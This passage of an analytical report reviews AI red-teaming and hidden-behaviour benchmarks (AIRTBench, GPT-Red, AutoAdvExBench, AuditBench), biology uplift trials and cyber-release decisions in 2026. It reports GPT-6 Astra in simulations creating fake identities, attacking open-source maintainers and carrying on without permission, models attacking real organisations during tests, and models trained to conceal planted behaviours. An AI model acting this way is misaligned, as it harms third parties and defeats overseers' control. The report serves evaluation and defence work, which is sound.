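| GPT-4.5 | 34 (49%) | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 (47%) | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 (41%) | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 (10%) | 1.0% |

GPT-4.5 had only about five attempts per challenge because OpenAI withdrew it during the study. This may be why it solved fewer challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite succeeding more often per attempt.

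Prompt injection was the easiest of the large groups of challenges. The six best models averaged a 49% success rate on it, and all twelve averaged 31%, though Dawson and colleagues describe 49% as the average across all models. They also write in their abstract that even the best performers scored below 26% on system exploitation and model inversion, but their detailed results give Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26% and 32%, respectively. The six best models averaged about 7% and 11%.

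The paper emphasizes that agents took minutes on challenges that took people hours or days. But the human times must include long breaks, since the average for one challenge was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 full days. They are therefore a poor measure of how much human work an agent saves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $6.70 per attempt, or about $14 per success ($6.70/0.469). Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 27 challenges, cost $0.13 per attempt and less than $1 per success. Although Gemini was the weaker model, it would be cheaper for an attacker who only needs easy targets.

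### Why ten attempts add so little

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 46.9% of its attempts and solved 61% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts. If every challenge were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.531^10, or 99.8%, of them. It solved fewer because the challenges differed widely in difficulty. It solved 22 in all ten attempts, 27 in none, and 21 in some. With equal difficulty, the expected number solved in all ten attempts or in none would be close to zero.

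The same results also give the share it would have solved with fewer attempts. If a model solved a challenge in c of ten attempts, the chance that k attempts picked from those ten include a success is

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging over the 70 challenges gives the middle column.

| Attempts per challenge | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Expected if all were equally hard |
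|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 53% | 72% |
| 5 | 58% | 96% |
| 10 | 61% | 99.8% |

Further attempts would have added even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four challenges exactly once. Ecologists use the number of species seen only once to predict how many new ones another day of sampling will find. By the same rule, an eleventh attempt at every challenge would have added about 0.4 newly solved challenges. In more than 7,000 attempts, the other eleven models solved only three challenges that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not. Several of the 24 challenges that no model solved are certainly solvable, including one that 99 of 444 human competitors had solved.

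The same split exists within groups of challenges but is not visible in their averages. Claude averaged 32% on model inversion because it solved two challenges eight times out of ten and never solved the other three.

An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances against a particular system. The first attempt will probably succeed if the system resembles the 22 challenges that were always solved, but repeated attempts will help little if it resembles the 27 that never were. An attacker with many possible targets can try each one once or twice and move on, and the share of targets where an attack ever succeeds matters more to that attacker than the chance of success on a single attempt. A defender learns more from ten attacks on the system in use than from any model's average score on a benchmark.

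Llama 4 Scout, a weak model, succeeded seven times, each time on a different challenge. That is almost exactly the number of different challenges expected if all were equally difficult. One was among the hardest in the set, and only 4 of 69 people had solved it. Seven successes are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that repeated attempts may help an attacker with a weak model more than one with a strong model.

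### An attacker trained against its targets

Developers have long since replaced the models tested in AIRTBench. The clearest results on attacker skill from 2026 come from GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for the final training stages of its recent production models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, while the models it attacked earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Automatic checks rejected attacks that changed anything a real outsider could not reach.

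Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept progressing after GPT-5.5 stalled. As in AIRTBench, the better attacker did noticeably better on the tasks where repeated attempts had stopped helping. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also met all three of its goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

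OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model it attacked and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. In another set of tests, in which the attack comes directly from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time. Because the attacker stayed the same, these figures measure the targets' resistance. They may overstate it for GPT-5.6, which was trained on this attacker's attacks, although the scenarios in the first test were new to it. However, the first test left out the protections that surround a model in a finished product, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

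The lesson from AIRTBench also applies to GPT-Red's 4% success rate. GPT-Red might have a 4% chance in every scenario, in which case 17 independent attempts would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a company should limit repeated attempts. Or it might always succeed in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, in which case the company should find and fix the weak scenario. Results for each scenario would show which is true.

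OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the model's scores, like AISI's results for restricted models, are only a forecast of what criminals may be able to do.

### Breaking defences from published research

AIRTBench's challenges are puzzles, which may be easier than attacks on systems that weren't designed as exercises. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference for image classifiers. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers have published many defences against such changes. In the benchmark, an agent tries to defeat 75 of these defences. Of these, 51 are the original research code or other people's versions of it, and 24 are tidy versions from a self-study course.

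The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each one. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. A program can calculate this, so scoring requires no judge. The test also resembles real work, since researchers in the field publish papers on breaking such defences.

| Model | Course exercises defeated, of 24 | Research code defeated, of 51 |
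|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 (75%) | 6 (12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 (54%) | 11 (22%) |

The paper also gives a count of nine for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code, which is still only 18%. Both models did far worse on research code than on the exercises. It is less certain which model was the better attacker, since each lead was only five defences and could be due to chance.

Many failures were due to programming problems rather than weak attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 research defences running in the form its attack needed, and no model defeated any of the 16 written for an old version of a programming library. Newer models program much better, so they would probably score higher even if their knowledge of attacks had not improved. Carlini and colleagues also warn that published attacks on some of the defences may have been in a model's training data,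 but giving the agent those attack papers barely changed its success rate.

### Finding behaviour that a model hides

A red team may also have to find out whether a model has a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI investigator can do this, using 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, then trained the models in two ways not to admit to it.

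The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. Another AI model decides whether any guess is right. The researchers ran every combination of target model and tools 16 times.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write many varied prompts and return the target's responses, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's internal workings helped less. The choice of target mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tool sets, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Success varied even more between individual behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs,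 but in one type of model it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where a simpler version of the best tool was available, the investigator never used it.

The rules are lenient about wrong guesses. An investigator can get credit for naming the right behaviour among ten guesses even if the other nine are wrong, whereas a company auditing its own model would have to check them all. Every target also has something to find, so the score does not measure false alarms. The rules are stricter about real flaws that the original model already had, which earn the investigator no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves during training.

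### Judges, vendors and moving targets

When an AI model judges whether attacks succeed, its mistakes matter most at low success rates. If the judge wrongly counts one failed attack in 1,000 as a success, the measured rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. That is trivial next to AuditBench's 35.5% but would account for a fifth of a measured rate of 0.5%. In the competition, a program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 in 34 of them. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion to pass. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

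The choice of denominator can affect an attack success rate more than the choice of judge. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for a verdict. Success rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies count attempts differently.

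The harness can also distort comparisons between attackers. In AIRTBench, Qwen 32B misformatted commands in 99.6% of its runs, so its two solved challenges are a poor measure of its attacking skill. The website's request limits interrupted 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs but only 16% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the subject. *AIRTBench* argues that AI agents could transform security work, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents the company's own AI red-teaming agent. This is a reason to be wary of the speed comparison, because the company chose what to measure. It casts less doubt on the solved challenges, because a flag is hard to fake and Dreadnode published its code and data. OpenAI is in a similar position, since it built the attacker, trained the target on the attacker's attacks and reported the improvement.

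Robustness results go out of date quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader counted one success, but a person who checked it found that the attack had failed. GPT-Red still succeeded in some of its attempts, so a tester with only the human attacks would have missed that the model could be broken. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and the latest models.

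Fixed targets, such as AIRTBench's challenges and AutoAdvExBench's defences, let testers compare attackers from different years, but they resemble current systems less over time. During GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues ran successive versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of a target. Later attackers did better against nearly all the target versions. With results for every pairing, a tester can tell whether a falling success rate comes from a stronger target or a weaker attacker.

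## Virology questions and a laboratory trial with novices

In a hacking test, a captured flag proves that the attack worked. Biology has no equivalent, because no responsible tester would ask people to try to make a dangerous virus. Researchers instead ask a model questions about laboratory work, or give beginners safer tasks and compare those who have AI with those who don't. The two methods gave very different impressions of the models of 2025.

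### Questions about failed experiments

Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Experts wrote its 322 questions, which test troubleshooting, the skill of working out why an experiment has gone wrong and what to change. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that nobody can learn this skill from a textbook alone. Trainees usually learn it by working beside someone experienced, and much of it is never published. Questions that anyone could answer with a search engine would not show whether a model can stand in for that experienced colleague.

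About three dozen leading virologists took portions of the test and averaged 22%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. This scoring favours the experts, because virology is a wide field and the model had to know all of it.

The specialists' low average could mean that the questions are very hard, or that the answer key partly reflects the habits of the laboratories where the authors trained. Later results make the second explanation less likely. Newer models working alone have scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, and they could hardly have done so by guessing individual authors' habits. With 322 questions, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank these models reliably, but their lead over the specialists' average is far too large to be due to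 chance.

The UK AI Security Institute has two private test sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best score was up to 60% higher than theirs, which works out to a score of about 61% (38 × 1.6). On troubleshooting questions, the lead was almost 90%.

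According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a doctorate could qualify as experts through, for example, four or more years in biosecurity policy. Policy specialists may never have had to fix a failing experiment, so a group of only laboratory scientists might have set a higher baseline. AISI also cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate gives.

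Question tests were more informative when models did badly on them. A model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through one. METR notes that companies could therefore use a score below the experts' to help rule out a risk. A high score does not show that a model can guide a beginner, because the beginner still has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one.

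### From the model to the person using it

In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to AI while the rest rely on their usual sources, then compare what the two groups achieve. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the AI. Participants may answer questions, write a plan or do physical work. The study usually costs more the closer the task is to what an attacker would have to do.

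*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with language models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

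However, the models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half what the newest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models, but they were clearly not getting the best available answers.

The UK institute went a step further and had non-experts write plans for a virology experiment. Participants with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as chances. If a share p of people succeed, the odds are

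p / (1 − p).

If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the AI group had done so, a percentage 3.4 times as high. If 40% of the internet group had done so, the same odds ratio would mean 76% of the AI group, less than twice as high. Either result would be a large gain, but people would still have to be able to carry out the plan.

### Eight weeks at the bench

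*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or working in biological fields. Between June and August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

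All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other group of 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The researchers gave participants goals but no step-by-step instructions, and no one could ask another person for help. Participants had unlimited attempts, and the researchers judged samples without knowing which group they came from.

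The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together represent important parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table shows this result and the result for cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
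| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on cell culture and finished about six days sooner, but the difference in completions was significant only among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the AI group's favour, so a two-sided test would have roughly doubled the P-value. Because the trial compared several tasks, this result could also be due to chance.

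Counting only final completions may miss partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent. It still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further.

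### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result depends on very few individuals. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and AI would have appeared to help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

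The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They did this after seeing the results, so the estimate carries less weight than one from a planned analysis. It suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

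Suppose 20% of novices complete some task without AI. The central estimate for those with AI is then 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. This range is consistent with AI doing some harm, making no difference or more than doubling the success rate, but a tripling is unlikely. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, so the trial does not prove that AI was useless.

The ratio for a longer project can also be higher than the ratio for a single task. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9 (1.42³). But tasks are not independent when the same capable people tend to succeed at all of them. The researchers' model, which allows for this, gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

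A larger trial could narrow these ranges. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 46 people per group, while detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430. A trial the size of Active Site's is therefore likely to detect a dramatic effect but could easily miss a moderate one.

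### Why good answers did not become good results

The gap between the two methods probably arises because the Virology Capabilities Test describes the problem clearly in an expert's words, while the participants had to write their own descriptions. Novices may not know which detail matters or which follow-up question to ask. Lay users of medical chatbots in the Oxford trial had similar difficulties. The age of the models cannot explain the whole gap, because participants could use o3, which had beaten 94% of the virologists.

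Some of the necessary skills may also be hard to teach in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video shows what a technique should look like. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The AI group lost confidence in the models during the study, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

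But the models were also at fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. The task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the physical work with an approach that could succeed, and 12 succeeded.

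The success rate in the lab was thus up to 41% (12/29), not 21% (12/56). It might have been lower if everyone had chosen correctly, since those who chose well may also have had better technique. Even so, poor advice evidently hindered participants more, and poor technique less, than the original analysis implied. That makes the result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice faster than beginners can gain years of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

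Hong and colleagues found no significant link in the trial between how heavily people used AI and whether they completed cell culture. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. The institute has published no figures from those studies, and more persistent people may both use a chatbot more and succeed more often.

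The participants also differed from the attackers governments fear. They had to work alone, had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined group could take years, recruit a trained biologist and learn to use the models well. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could do. METR argues that trials with teams of experts are essential too, though they are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

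There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. The nearest new evidence comes from a test of AI agents and a trial on hacking. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data, without a person at the bench. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applies the trial method to hacking, with 157 participants of varying skill and 2025 models, and reports limited evidence of uplift.

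### Acting on question tests or waiting for a trial

Some developers have added protections because question-based tests no longer let them rule out that a model could help a beginner. The argument for doing so without waiting for clearer evidence is that the possible harm is large and trials are slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. Safeguards can take months to build. If a company waits for a trial to find a clear effect before it starts building them, its model will be unprotected in the meantime, and the models in the trial will already be old.

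Forecasts give a rough idea of the stakes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the other group did. At $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion to the expected loss for that year, so a safeguard that removed a tenth of the extra risk would be worth $400 million.

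People who would wait for measured uplift can reply that the same forecasters were wrong about the trial. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.2% and expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If experts expect too much from AI in the laboratory, protections based on their fears may be stricter than necessary.

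Strict filters on dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate ones, and most people who ask about viruses are not planning an attack. Question tests don't help developers decide when to stop adding protections, because once every new model beats the experts, a high score can no longer distinguish a model that makes beginners dangerous from one that merely knows a great deal. Trials can make that distinction, and they are not prohibitively expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

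METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what results on the quicker question tests mean. In advance, developers would build safeguards and consider which results should make them mandatory. This is a sensible compromise for closed models, because a company can tighten their protections after release. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them if a later trial finds a risk. The decision to release such models has to rest on the evidence available beforehand, which may come mostly from question tests.

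Even for closed models, a policy of waiting for a trial has to specify how large the trial must be. If a model doubled beginners' odds of success, a trial with groups the size of Active Site's and equally low success rates would fail to detect the effect almost two times in three.

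## How test results have changed releases and official warnings

Developers have restricted models because of cybersecurity test results, without waiting for a trial to measure how much the models would help attackers. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the easiest to follow because the company makes them under a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

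### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. The company's framework uses that level for models that remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

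In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, which it said "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". It also limited access to the model's strongest cyber functions.

Acting before there is proof makes sense when one mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose protections cost C, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost H. If p is the probability that the model is past the threshold, and the protections work, they are worth having when

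p > C / H.

If H is 20 times C, the company should add the protections when the probability that the model is past the threshold is above 5%. That probability may still be above 5% after the model fails a test. Suppose testers start with a probability of 50%, and a model past the threshold would still fail one time in ten because of a weak harness or a small budget, while a model below it would always fail. After a failure, the probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, so the company should still add the protections. It would need a stronger test to justify leaving them out.

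OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presents evidence from a benchmark and from expert-led assessments. The benchmark was an internal version of ExploitBench with 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In the expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws and combined them to break out of the browser and run commands on the underlying computer. These assessments are more relevant than the benchmark to the Critical level, which requires a model to find flaws as well as exploit them.

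OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets but still concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. OpenAI made the decision three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result, which is better evidence for the other route to Critical, carrying out a whole attack when given a general goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* presents the models' behaviour in that test as support for OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are Critical, but the support is only partial because both models began with access to the internal network.

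OpenAI has kept restrictions in place since then. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company responds to the Zero Energy result by pointing out that AISI tested a pre-release version. It says the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and that users who want broader access must pass an additional security check.

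### Anthropic's limits and Washington's change of course

In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to approved partners when it launched on 1 September. Withholding a model keeps it from users who would get round its filters, but also from most defenders.

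Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In September 2026 the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached only the lower threshold, and it still released the model. Reaching a threshold therefore does not always stop a release. The effect depends on which protections the developer requires at that level.

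The Trump administration had abolished security reviews of AI that it considered too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos, arranged voluntary tests at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and considered making reviews of new models mandatory. It was unclear what standards CAISI would use. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the administration had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests by the end of August.

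### What the NCSC told organisations to do

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the NCSC urged all organisations to review their defences. He advised them to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also forecast that open-weight models will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

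His advice, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine summarise it, was to:

- disconnect services that don't need the internet, and put the rest behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private connection);
- keep a record of every exposed system and who is responsible for it;
- repair flaws within hours, not days;
- watch continuously for signs of a break-in, and be able to isolate and restore systems while essential services keep running;
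- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside;
- use passkeys (a replacement for passwords) where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse for an attack.

Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of these measures was new. This makes the advice easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether Zero Energy accurately predicts attacks on real companies. Disconnecting a forgotten server also protects an organisation from human attackers. The demand to repair flaws within hours depends more on AI making attacks faster, and it is harder to meet. A small firm may have nobody on duty at night, and a hurried update can break a service that customers need.

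AISI also shared its findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber. The Jakarta Post reports that Burnham said the world was at a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### The argument for tracking

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that the aim is to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The argument for tracking AI capabilities has four premises: capabilities change faster than institutions react, harm can follow soon after a new capability, tests reveal the capability early, and people act on early notice. If all four are true, tracking prevents some harm, and it is worth doing if the harm prevented is greater than the cost of the tests.

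There is good evidence that AI capabilities change faster than most institutions do. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* describes an NCSC warning from May 2025 that AI could help attackers exploit flaws faster than ever by 2027. Nineteen months later, the NCSC considered risk analyses from 2025 obsolete. If the length of hacking task that models can manage doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grew about 16-fold over those nineteen months. When ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI attacks, they noted that Parliament was still considering a bill to protect critical services. A single organisation can move faster, as AISI did when it strengthened the controls on its own tests about two months after an incident in July.

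Harm has also followed quickly in some cases. Attackers were using ARTEX, the open-source program that coordinates AI agents, within weeks of its publication. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google disrupted the first attack campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for an unknown flaw. But most of the attacks that the NCSC observed in the autumn exploited familiar weaknesses and did not require the best models. Tests of the newest models are of little use in predicting when such attacks will begin. In biology, good scores on question tests have not led to a comparable series of attacks.

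Tests reveal a capability early enough if defenders can prepare between the public warning and the date when attackers get the capability. AISI published the Zero Energy result about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. If an open-weight model repeats the result four to seven months after that release, defenders will have had one to four months from the publication. That is enough time to disconnect unneeded servers, but probably not to replace an old payment system. Organisations that acted on OpenAI's announcement of 1 September had three more months, but they had to rely on OpenAI's own claims about what the model could do.

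The evidence that people act on early warnings is mixed. Developers have restricted their models, and governments have issued advice. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, NCSC New Zealand responded to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview by recommending that organisations review their security. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, British ministers asked company boards to take charge of cybersecurity, get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and use the UK NCSC's services, including its free warnings.

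Organisations may not follow the advice they are given. In late November 2026, a year and a half after the NCSC's forecast, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many online services into a fifth day. The government has not disclosed the attackers' methods, so it is unclear whether the department had ignored a warning. A better test would be to scan the same organisations before and after the December advice and count how many had disconnected exposed systems or fixed known flaws. Until someone does this, there is a stronger argument for tracking benchmarks to guide decisions about releasing models than to inform public warnings.

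### Objections to relying on tests

AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. Critics could reasonably ask why a government should pay for tests that new models solve right away.

The test was arguably still informative, because AISI learned from a simulation rather than an attack that its forecasts were too low. To measure the next model's progress, though, testers will have to add defenders who fight back or build a harder test. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI developed it to save computing power for results that are still uncertain.

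Another objection is that developers grade themselves. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, ran many of the tests and decided what the results meant. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises how OpenAI presented Astra. Outside testers had found that, in simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack people who maintain open-source software. It sometimes asked for permission and carried on without receiving it. OpenAI included these findings in the model's system card but not in the launch announcement, which portrayed Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor.

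A developer benefits from making its model look safe and can also benefit from making it look powerful, so grading its own model could bias the results in either direction. After the incidents of July 2026, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, Out-Law noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That explanation is hard to believe for AISI's own incident, because AISI is a government body and the incident it discovered exposed weaknesses in its own testing.

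Outside tests are the best answer to developers grading their own models, but they depend on voluntary access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, and de Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The administration withdrew that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume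 the arrangement is permanent.

AISI doesn't test every model it can access. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests the computing power used in training as one way to identify them. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking could go untested.

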